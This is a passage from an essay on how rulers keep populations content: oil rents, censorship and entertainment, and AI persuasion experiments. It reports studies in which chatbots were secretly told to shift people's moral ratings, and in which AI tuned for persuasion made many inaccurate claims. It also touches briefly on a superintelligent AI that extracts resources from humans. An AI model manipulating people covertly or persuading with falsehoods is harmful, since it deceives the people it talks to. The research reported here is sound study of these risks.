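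Some political scientists doubt that oil wealth hinders democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no clear link between the two when they followed individual countries over long periods, and Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, thought the field might be further from consensus than it had been a decade earlier. One worry is that bad government might lead countries to pump more oil, rather than result from it. Ross answers that conflict and dictatorship scare off oil companies and so reduce drilling, which means any bias should make oil look less harmful than it is.

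If oil keeps dictators in office, public contentment may not be the reason. In *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013) found that oil income made it less likely that a rival group would seize power and set up a new dictatorship, but did not make democratisation less likely. Oil income also raised military spending, which they suggest may deter coups. If so, much of the money that appears to buy citizens' contentment is going to the army.

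Not all oil rulers spend their revenue on their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and neither had changed rulers since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the oil wealth, and infant deaths were still 109 per thousand in 2010. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) tries to explain the difference, using British diplomatic records to trace how Oman's rulers made their decisions.

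When companies found oil in Oman in the 1960s, Sultan Said refused to share the wealth. His 1968 budget gave 75% to defence and about 2% to health and education together. He thought schools produced rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". An armed revolt in the southern region of Dhofar turned Marxist and set out to liberate the whole country, and a second movement began to organise young people in the north. In July 1970 the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing. Within days he ordered schools, clinics and water supplies. The number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973, and British dispatches reported that Dhofaris were returning to loyalty.

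Oil income let Qaboos pay for both welfare and force. He kept raising military spending, and by 1976 his army had defeated the rebels.

Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern worldwide. Welfare improved consistently only where an oil-rich government faced an organised movement that wanted to take over the state. In the 15 years after such a threat appeared, secondary school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher than in oil states without one. Separatist movements had no such effect, presumably because better services don't satisfy people who want their own country. Most of the movements that did have an effect were left-wing, and there is too little evidence to judge religious or fascist ones.

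Compared with the 80-state study, this is better evidence that fear of revolt makes rulers spend more on their people. It also shows that the spending can continue after that fear fades. Oman's leftists had practically vanished by the late 1970s, but the government still provides generous services decades later. Welfare programmes are hard to withdraw, partly because cutting them gives opponents something to rally around. But that is also a kind of fear, and no sultan has yet been able to cut them without any risk.

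### When the money falls short

The uprisings of 2011 tested many Arab governments' bargains with their citizens at once. In *The Arab Uprisings and The Path to National Peace and Sustainable Development*, Makdisi, Soto and Amine (2022) describe how governments responded according to their means. The rich Gulf monarchies, and to some extent Algeria, increased transfers. Morocco and Jordan made limited political reforms, and Egypt turned to repression. Gulf monarchies also used force. Bahrain's government crushed mass protests in March 2011 with the help of Saudi troops.

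Achy (2012), in *The Breakdown of the Arab Authoritarian Bargain*, offers two explanations for the revolts. The first is that rulers cut benefits for workers, peasants and civil servants and moved their favours to a small elite of businesspeople and landowners, while the number of unemployed graduates grew. In the model, this is a fall in S. The second is that a younger, better-educated population no longer accepted the bargain and valued freedom and dignity above anything an authoritarian regime could give it, which corresponds to a rise in w.

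The two explanations imply different remedies, because money can fix the first problem but not the second. Nearly every government in the region tried money first, raising public wages and subsidies. In Algeria this worked for some years, until mass protests forced the president out in 2019. The rulers of Egypt and Tunisia combined payments with concessions and repression, but still fell. Both explanations probably applied in those two countries, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

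Rising living standards were not enough to prevent revolt. Output per working-age person rose in the rebelling countries in the two decades before 2010, although about one young worker in five across the region was unemployed. Makdisi and colleagues therefore changed the Desai model so that citizens, who know little about what the government has or who gets it, compare their share with the share they expected. In this model, a ruler can pay people more each year and still lose their support if they believe others are getting much more.

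Generosity can also put a government at risk, because people come to expect free services that it may later be unable to fund. Vlaskamp (2025), in *Pathways to instability*, studied 29 oil states during the 1980s, when the price of crude fell from almost $37 a barrel to less than $20. The countries that became unstable all had little oil per head but depended heavily on exporting it. Each also had widespread patronage, a good deal of political freedom, or relatively extensive public services.

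Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, found that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but handing over a small share can set it off. Payments made directly to people prevented conflict better than payments to local governments.

### The intelligence curse

In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied the oil comparison to AI in an essay series called *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes and profits, and can affect who holds power, through votes or credible threats. Governments build schools and courts largely because educated people with secure property produce more. If AI can do nearly all work more cheaply, governments will lose that economic reason to fund them, even if parents still want human teachers.

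AI differs from oil in ways that make the problem harder. Rulers of oil states have a reason to develop their people's skills because the oil could run out, but a country can't run out of AI. Oil states also still need human soldiers and officials, whom AI and robots might replace. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. A state needs its taxpayers less as its revenue comes to resemble that of Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75% from oil. By comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022.

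They know the Omani case and give three reasons not to rely on it. Fear of revolt doesn't remove the ruler's underlying incentive to neglect people. A ruler who has bought people off can return to repression later. And AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could let a state detect nearly every threat and defeat any armed uprising. The third reason is the strongest, because it implies that p will approach zero. Oman's long record of payment is some evidence against the second, but only for a state that still depends on people to guard and run it.

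If this argument is right, rule by contentment is less likely than it first appears. Like the very strong AI systems Bales considers, human rulers with such systems would have no selfish reason to please anyone. They would do so only out of goodwill or because they still had something to fear.

When the authors presented *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong, a forum for debate about AI, one reader rejected the standard story of the resource curse because Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for comparing them to prove anything about institutions. He also thought that AI able to run a whole economy would already be dangerous enough to kill everyone, which would make lost jobs a minor concern. Another reader considered economic pressure weak and slow, and expected coups, propaganda and lobbying with AI to do the damage first. The authors replied that coups and lobbying become easier once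 people have lost their economic role, and conceded that their essays discuss propaganda only in passing.

The complaint about the resource curse has some force. There is much better evidence that oil helps dictators survive than that it makes them neglect their people, since Oman provided for its people and Equatorial Guinea neglected them on the same income. Some advocates badly overstate the case. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI, lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as oil states and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. Oman's low child mortality rate is hard to reconcile with that claim.

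Things other than revolt can also restrain a powerful ruler. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI so strong that humans would always lose more than they gained by punishing it, which is in effect the case of p = 0. People can still do tolerably well if they can leave, because rival AIs then compete for them by promising to take less, much as low-tax countries attract the rich. If people can't leave, a patient AI may still prefer to tax them year after year than to take everything at once. Both results require people to have something worth taking, and either several rulers or a far-sighted one. A single worldwide system would leave people nowhere else to go.

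### Dividends and taxes

Gulf governments have been trying to trim what they give. In June 2025 Oman decreed the region's first personal income tax, a 5% levy on annual income above 42,000 rials (about $109,000) that is due to start in 2028. It spares all but the richest, which suggests that a government that has long paid for political quiet is wary of taxing its citizens. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) studied which benefits citizens would defend by asking Qataris to choose between competing subsidies and types of state spending. Their choices produced a clear and reliable ranking. A ruler with such a ranking could save money by cutting the benefits that people would miss least.

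Proposals to share the income from AI have also multiplied. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares several, starting from no intervention, in three situations: AI remains a tool, fully automates some essential tasks, or automates all of them. The income would have to come from whoever owns the machines. *Position* recommends a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it soon, before they lose all incentive to look after their citizens.

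A regular payment to every citizen could protect people from poverty, and if Cordella and Onder are right about direct transfers, it would also be unusually effective at keeping them quiet. Whether people keep any power depends on who can stop the payments. Drago and Laine point to Norway, which had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Its national fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and voters can remove a government that misuses it.

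## Entertainment, censorship and the loss of interest in politics

In the model of the authoritarian bargain, a ruler can pay citizens less once they stop caring about policy. He can do this without convincing them that his policies are good, as long as they think about other things and finding out what the government has done takes slightly more trouble than most people will go to.

In an interview with Stanford CIS, a research centre on the internet and society, the political scientist Margaret Roberts discusses two forms of censorship, friction and flooding. Friction makes information a little harder to reach, and flooding supplies plenty of other material that is easier to reach. Small differences can have large effects because internet users are mostly impatient. Open censorship can backfire, she says, because it signals that the government is trying to hide something. A reader whose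 page loads slowly may just blame the connection and open another page.

### Free access to the uncensored internet

China's Great Firewall, a set of filters that block foreign websites, is easy to get round. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, report that it blocked nine of the world's 20 most popular news sites, but that software for reaching them was free or cost up to $25 a month. Nobody had faced charges merely for reading a blocked site. Even so, only 1% to 8% of Chinese internet users regularly bought such software.

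To find out why, Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing, one of them among the best and most liberal in the country. They set aside 331 who already used the software and gave a random two-thirds of the other 1,476 free use of a fast, reliable tool for 18 months. It took less than a minute to set up. In a separate draw, they chose two-thirds of the students to receive four months of encouragement to read foreign news. Some students therefore had only access, some had encouragement they could not act on, some had both, and some had neither.

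The encouragement began with two months of newsletters about foreign news sites and the stories that Chinese outlets left out. Four quizzes followed, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find within minutes on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*.

Access alone had little effect. Only 53% of the students given the tool activated it, despite six reminders, whereas 86% of those who won a free account on a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news.

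The quizzes changed this, though the newsletters didn't. Encouraged students began spending 5.6 minutes a week on the *Times*. After the payments stopped, they still read it for about five times as long each week as active users with access alone. They read more when the paper had more news that Chinese outlets had suppressed. In the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, their reading time was 157% above average.

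At the end of the experiment, in April 2017, 1,372 students completed a final survey. Those who had received both access and encouragement differed from students without access in several ways:

| Measure | Students with access and encouragement |
|---|---|
| Quiz on seven recent censored events | 0.9 more correct answers |
| Awareness of protests in Greater China | 42.4% more likely to have heard of them |
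| Trust in the central government (0 to 10) | 1.58 points lower |
| Satisfaction with its political performance (0 to 10) | 1.31 points lower |
| Forecast of China's economic growth in 2017 | 5.92%, or 0.9 percentage points lower |
| Plans for graduate school abroad | 13.5 percentage points more common, against 21.1% |
| Taking part in protests or voting in local elections | No difference |

These averages include students who never used the tool. Since 47% of the group read foreign news regularly, the effect on those readers was probably about twice as large.

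Chen and Yang think the students had stayed away from foreign news mainly because they underestimated how much they would learn from it, and could not discover their mistake without reading some. The reason was not that they believed everything the state told them. At the start, more than 99% knew about internet censorship, and about 69% would not say they completely trusted the central government. Fear does not seem to explain it either, because most participants were willing to visit pornographic sites on a tool they knew kept a log. The researchers can't rule out a simpler explanation, that the quizzes started a habit.

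The news also spread slowly. If one student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate's chance of answering a question about it rose by 12.7 percentage points. People who haven't heard of an event don't know to ask about it, and those who have may feel that telling others is riskier than reading alone. Low demand protects a censor only until someone raises it. In a simulation, giving every student on campus free access raised the share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers by only 3 points, but adding the encouragement raised it to 98%.

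The experiment is strong evidence about knowledge and attitudes, but much weaker evidence about whether people will challenge the government. Fewer than 5% of the students had ever joined a protest, and organised protest is rare in Beijing, so the study could hardly have detected a small increase. Many of the newly informed students planned to leave the country. They also did not always judge the country more accurately, as their forecast for the Shanghai stock market was slightly less accurate than the other students' forecast.

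### Television in East Germany and Italy

Most East Germans could also get foreign news and entertainment from West German television. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) found that this television had strengthened support for the communist regime. Scholars had long assumed that it undermined communism by showing people how much better the West lived.

Kern and Hainmueller used differences in reception to estimate how watching West German television affected East Germans' support for their regime. Terrain and distance kept the signal from most of the Dresden district, where 64% of the people in one survey never watched it, compared with 2% elsewhere. An East German youth research institute carried out the survey between November 1988 and February 1989 and kept it secret. Its 3,564 respondents, mostly teenagers and young adults, put unmarked questionnaires into a sealed urn.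 Among people who would have watched if they could, watching raised support for the regime by an estimated 11% to 15%, on questions such as whether they felt closely attached to East Germany.

The most likely reason is that television made life less dull. Watching it raised people's satisfaction with their leisure by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Television may also have made the West less appealing to some viewers by showing its crime and unemployment, but the evidence for that is weaker.

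People's behaviour fits the survey. East Germans could lose their jobs for applying to emigrate, yet between 1985 and 1988 the parts of the Dresden district without West German television had 6.0 applications per thousand residents, against 2.8 in the parts with full or partial reception. The authorities eventually noticed the effect. In 1961 party youth squads had torn down aerials that pointed west, but by the late 1980s local officials in Weissenberg were pleading to keep an illegal satellite dish, because residents had become "much more content" and had withdrawn every application to leave. In August 1988 the party leadership legalised almost all private use of satellite dishes.

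Fifteen months later the Berlin Wall fell. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) describes a later study in which Kern argued that West German television had not helped to spur the revolution, although some accounts credit it with spreading word of the protests that brought the regime down. Television had apparently made young East Germans more content with their government, but this did not prevent its collapse.

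In democratic Italy, Silvio Berlusconi's commercial network, Mediaset, broadcast soap operas, cartoons, quiz shows and sport, and had no news programmes until 1991. About half the population could receive it well in 1985, and nearly everyone could by 1990. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017) compared similar municipalities that got a good signal earlier or later because of chance differences in terrain. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party, Forza Italia, won about 1 percentage point more of the vote in places with early reception. The difference lasted through five elections, until 2008. It was close to 10 points among people who had first watched before the age of ten or after 55.

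Older and younger viewers seem to have changed for different reasons. Older viewers grew attached to the channels and later watched their news, which favoured Berlusconi, so persuasion may explain their votes. Those who had watched as children did worse as adults on reading and arithmetic tests. They were also less interested in politics and less likely to join voluntary associations. This is the best evidence in these studies that entertainment can reduce civic interest for decades.

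But it did not make people passive. The less engaged viewers still voted, often for an outsider who attacked professional politicians. By 2013 the effect on Forza Italia had disappeared, and voters in the same municipalities were giving extra votes to the Five Star Movement, an anti-establishment party led by a former comedian. A government that hoped to stay in office by keeping its voters amused could have lost to either party.

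### Posts that change the subject

Governments can also supply distractions themselves. Journalists and scholars long believed that the Chinese state employed people to pose as ordinary citizens online and argue with its critics. In 2014 a blogger published two years of emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in southern China. The emails included copies of posts that officials had sent in to claim credit for writing them. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 posts from the emails and sorted them by content.

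The writers of the Chinese social media posts that King and colleagues studied almost never argued with anyone. About 80% of the posts were what the researchers call cheerleading, which includes patriotic slogans, inspiring quotations and praise for revolutionary heroes. Government agencies wrote more than 99% of the posts, apparently as part of their staff's ordinary duties. The researchers estimate that officials across China write about 448 million such posts a year.

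The posts came in bursts, some just after events that might lead to protests, which suggests that they were meant to distract readers. Changing the subject may draw attention away from a criticism that a reply would keep in view. When riots broke out in Shanshan, in the western region of Xinjiang, in the summer of 2013, the Zhanggong office circulated a message about them at 5.30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development and the "China Dream", President Xi Jinping's slogan for national revival.

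King and colleagues infer from the content and timing of officials' posts that the aim was to distract the public. The largest burst, of more than 18,000 posts, praised fallen heroes around the spring festival when Chinese families tend their ancestors' graves. The researchers point out that this festival has often drawn protests, but officials might well praise the dead on that day anyway. About half of the posts whose location is known were on government websites, where they probably distracted few people who were about to protest. Even if officials did mean to distract the public, this evidence doesn't show that they succeeded.

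### Taking an amusement away

A government that relies on entertainment to keep people content has to be careful about taking it away. In the East German town of Marienberg, the postal authorities ordered the removal of a satellite dish that brought West German television to 4,000 households. The order led to mass protests by people who had not been marching for free elections, and even local party officials advised leaving the dish in place.

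Something similar happened on a much larger scale in China on 29 September 2014, when the government suddenly blocked Instagram during large pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong. Millions of mainland Chinese used the app to share photographs. Roberts told Stanford CIS that obvious censorship can give people a reason to find ways round it, a pattern she and Will Hobbs had described in their study of the block.

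In the sample, 53% of users kept using Instagram, which required software that bypassed the Great Firewall, and the rest gave it up. One such app, VPN Express, rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. The software also gave access to every other blocked site, and more than six times as many people in China as usual joined Twitter that day.

Almost 80% of the accounts that the newcomers followed first belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. But by their second day, the newcomers were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did. Views also jumped for Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked, including pages about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

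This result and that of the Beijing experiment, in which students with free access ignored political news, can both be right. The newcomers to Twitter were less likely than other new users to become politically active in the long run, but there were so many of them that even a small share made a difference. Among the people who discussed the death of the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo on Twitter in July 2017, about three times as many had joined in the week after the block as normal sign-up rates would predict. The Hong Kong protests had also given people something to look for, although the rush to Twitter began with the block, not the protests.

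Hobbs and Roberts do not think censorship usually backfires like this. They expect it to backfire when a ban is sudden, what people have lost is hard to replace, and the state rarely punishes evasion. China's government had acted more gradually against Google, slowing it down for years before blocking it completely. In the months after the Instagram block, the government made the firewall harder to get through.

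### AI companions and made-to-order entertainment

None of these studies involved AI, but they suggest what might change with AI-made entertainment and AI companions, the chatbots that people use as friends or partners. The most obvious change is to flooding. Officials wrote the Chinese posts by hand, and a language model could write as many in far less time. That may matter less than it seems, because readers have only so many hours a day to be distracted.

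Tailoring entertainment to each person's taste could matter more. East Germans were glad of programmes that broadcasters had made for somebody else. A system that makes a film for one viewer, and changes the next one if she gets bored, would compete more strongly with the news, which the Beijing students already found easy to ignore.

Companions might also replace some of the conversations in which people learn things they weren't looking for. The students who heard about censored events from a roommate didn't need to know what to ask. A companion could likewise raise such subjects unprompted, or it could always avoid them. Its owner would decide which, and could also use it to persuade people directly.

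Companions could also make this kind of rule more fragile. The Instagram users who evaded the block tended to be those who had received the most likes and comments. If attachment is what makes people resist, somebody who has confided in the same companion for years may be much harder to placate with a substitute. A government that kept its population quiet this way could not safely switch the companions off, or even change their personalities suddenly.

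There is no evidence yet on whether AI companions reduce interest in politics, and usage figures can't show whether they do. Finding that heavy users are lonelier or vote less wouldn't settle the question either, since lonely or politically uninterested people may be more likely to turn to companions. Kern and Hainmueller faced the same problem when they studied West German television in East Germany. A simple comparison of East Germans who watched it with those who didn't showed almost no difference in support for the regime. The effect appeared only when they used the fact that poor reception kept most people around Dresden from watching. To study companions, researchers would need a similar accident of access, or an experiment that gave companions to some people at random and followed everyone's political activity for years.

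Even that could take a long time to produce an answer. The Italian children who grew up with Mediaset showed its effects as adults, in elections ten and twenty years later. Children who were under ten when chatbots became popular in 2023 are still too young to vote.

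## How far persuasion and indoctrination can change people, and for how long

A ruler can also try to change people's minds directly. How much this would help him depends on how far persuasion moves people, how long the change lasts, and whether it affects their values and actions as well as their opinions. Researchers have measured the immediate effect of AI chatbots on opinions quite precisely, but usually after a single conversation. Studies of schooling under authoritarian governments cover years of teaching, and one tests for effects half a century later. In these studies, though, it is harder to separate the effect of the lessons from that of everything else in the pupils' lives.

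### A single conversation with an AI

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in 2025 and reported the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion up to that time. The researchers tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model for about nine minutes, and then rated the statement again. The models argued for positions on 707 issues. The researchers compared these people's final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means that the two groups' average ratings differed by 10 points on the scale, not that one person in ten changed sides.

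A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by about 9. Larger models persuaded better, but ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points. Tailoring the arguments to a person's background and stated views, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Telling models to give facts and evidence worked better, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as they could.

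The training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text also made a big difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also built a second model that scored at least 12 possible replies at every turn and chose the one most likely to persuade. With its help, a small model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Owning the biggest machines would therefore not be enough to give a ruler a monopoly on persuasion.

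The changes that made models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate. The researchers had an AI model with web search check the claims, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of all the claims as accurate, but one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to provide information. The researchers estimated that a model using every method at once would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they initially disagreed, but that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

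People are harder to persuade on subjects they know well. In a study that *Nature* published in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues asked more than 2,300 Americans to chat with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president in 2024. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the AI's candidate by only 2 or 3 points out of 100. A similar experiment in Massachusetts on legalising psychedelic drugs produced effects of more than ten points, probably because most voters had thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump. The AI had some effect even though the participants knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

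A government that people have lived under for years is more like a famous candidate than an obscure ballot measure, so the smaller figure may be the better guide to how much one conversation could change citizens' opinions of their ruler.

### AI against expert persuaders

These results don't show whether a government would gain anything by replacing its human propagandists with AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with skilled people in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments they discussed British policy questions, typically for 14 minutes.

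The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters had been world champions. They chose the issues themselves by vote, had three weeks' notice, and received pay for about eight hours of research. The best persuaders could win £1,000. AI still beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Their average effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
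|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written in their place. They wrote longer messages with more facts, but they did not become significantly more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

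The AI normally replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of these claims very closely predicted how persuasive each group was.

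So these systems had an advantage because they could give people more reasons in the time available, not because they had found irresistible wording. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants who heard more false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had lied. The AI would also cost a ruler much less than a staff of debaters, and it could talk to everyone at once.

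In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The contest suited the AI in some ways, because it took place entirely in writing, between strangers, and nobody could paste in prepared text. Canvassers usually meet people face to face, and a friend or family doctor might persuade someone who would ignore a stranger.

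### How quickly the effect fades

Most of the persuasive effect of one conversation soon fades. A month after the *Science* experiments, participants who had talked to GPT-4o still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after the same interval.

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the people who had talked to debaters, canvassers or AI. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of those who had discussed policy rated their opinions again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. Human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, about 5% of its original size, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

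The effect appears to fade more slowly over time. If people had kept losing about 60% of the change every month, as they did in the first, only about a ten-thousandth would have been left after ten months. This comparison is rough because it combines different experiments and the true remaining effect could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points. A ruler would also want to know whether nearly everyone stayed slightly persuaded or a few people changed their minds for good, which the average doesn't show.

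### Values and actions

A ruler who wanted lasting contentment would need to change people's moral judgments as well as their opinions about policy. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. The participants then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later, although only 26 people were in that comparison. Ratings of cases discussed with a neutral chatbot stayed about the same.

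The effect surprisingly didn't fade, but there is reason to be cautious, because the chatbot nearly always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one next time anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled out this explanation. But ratings in the neutral cases already averaged near the middle, so any drift from both ends would largely have cancelled out. The chatbot also had no consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer, and someone who judges favouritism half a point less harshly has not necessarily stopped valuing fairness.

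The evidence on actions is much better. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models ask them to support causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Anyone who agreed to sign a petition had to go to a separate website and enter a real name and email address. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

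Neither experiment found a correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how much it increased signing. Giving information about the issue did the most to change opinions but the least to get people to sign. A model free to combine several techniques, such as stirring emotions, asking for small commitments and helping people plan when to act, raised signing by 23.7 points. Conversations mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, but mainly got signatures from people who already did.

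This matters for managed contentment because a ruler who wants political quiet needs people not to act. None of these experiments measured whether AI can talk people out of joining a protest or founding a party. That might be easier than persuading them to act, since they would only have to stay at home. But the results give no reason to assume that someone persuaded to think better of the government would also be less likely to oppose it. Signing a petition and giving away part of a £1 bonus are also very small actions, and they reveal little about what people would do when more was at stake.

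### Textbooks and youth movements

Schools teach pupils for years, and an authoritarian government can set the curriculum. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new high school politics textbooks with the stated aim of shaping students' beliefs. The books added passages on the rule of law and on how citizens can take part in politics, and compared state-owned companies to the pillars that hold up skyscrapers.

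*Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2014) estimates the effect of the textbooks by using the fact that provinces adopted them in different years. The researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University. Students from the same province who had started high school a year apart might have used entirely different textbooks. The researchers compared the difference between these students with the difference between the same year groups in provinces that had not yet switched. This removes the influence of anything that affected a whole province or a whole year group nationwide.

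Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. This difference was larger than the one associated with belonging to the party's youth organisation. They were also more likely to call China democratic and to distrust unrestricted markets. The researchers estimate that the books persuaded about 20% of the students who would not otherwise have held the government's preferred views. Students' trust in banks, foreign investors and other people stayed the same, so they did not become more trusting in general.

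The books did not significantly change attitudes to ethnic minorities or to protecting the environment, although the government had wanted to change both. The researchers suggest that students may have seen environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, which the government also promoted. The published version of the study, *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017), describes the evidence on students' behaviour as mixed.

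Peking University's students are an elite, and the same government wrote both the old and the new textbooks. The 20% therefore measures only what the revision added, not the effect of a whole upbringing under party rule. These attitudes could also change. Students in Chen and Yang's Beijing study came to trust the central government less within 18 months of getting access to foreign news and encouragement to read it.

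Nazi Germany went much further. Its schools taught racial hatred in every subject, and the Hitler Youth continued the lessons after school. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (2015), the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth looked for lasting effects in two national surveys from 1996 and 2006, with 5,300 respondents whose parents and grandparents were German. They counted people as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions about Jews.

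About 10% of Germans born in the 1930s met this standard, against 4% of all respondents. Part of the gap arose because older Germans were more anti-Semitic in general. When the researchers compared the 1930s group only with other people born before 1950, and allowed for education and other differences, the gap shrank from 5.8 percentage points to 3.9. The remaining gap had lasted more than fifty years, despite the regime's defeat and decades in which most German institutions condemned its ideas.

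Among people who grew up under the Nazis, the increase in anti-Semitism was largest in places that had voted for anti-Semitic parties before the First World War. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that indoctrination works best when it builds on what a community already believes.

Nobody can calculate how quickly the children's beliefs faded, because there is no comparable survey from 1945. They also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation, which may have shaped some of their later attitudes. Men born in the 1920s, who had spent more of their school years under the Nazis, were not unusually likely to be committed anti-Semites. The researchers attribute this to the deaths of many of the most fanatical, who had joined military units with very high casualties. About nine in ten of those born in the 1930s were not committed anti-Semites by this strict measure, though many held milder prejudices.

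German reunification made it possible to estimate how fast taught preferences fade once the teaching ends. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found that East Germans wanted the state to do more for people than West Germans did, even after allowing for differences in income. The gap was larger among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. East Germans' views were moving towards those of West Germans, at a pace that would close the gap in one or two generations.

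The regime had taught people this preference, or at least accustomed them to it, and it faded much more slowly than the effects of a conversation do. But they did not keep any loyalty to the regime along with it. The same people had brought down their government in 1989.

### Why sceptics expect less

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most people think. They check what they hear against what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has their interests at heart. In his view, most mass persuasion fails, and propaganda that seems to succeed mainly tells people what they were ready to accept. The German results fit this view well, and so does the finding that most of the signatures AI gathered came from people who already agreed with the petition.

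Evidence from election campaigns also supports the sceptics. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in which American campaigns contacted voters by means such as doorstep visits, phone calls and post. Their best estimate was that this contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Some campaigns did persuade people months before the vote, but the effect had faded by election day.

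AI's much larger effects come from experiments that paid people to take part in a conversation, whereas people canvassed at home can close the door. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people's attention may be a bigger obstacle than finding the right technique. But people in the *Science* experiments needed to send only two messages to earn their fee and continued for an average of seven, so many apparently didn't mind talking longer. A ruler who supplied the assistant that everyone used for work, shopping and company would also find it much easier to get their attention.

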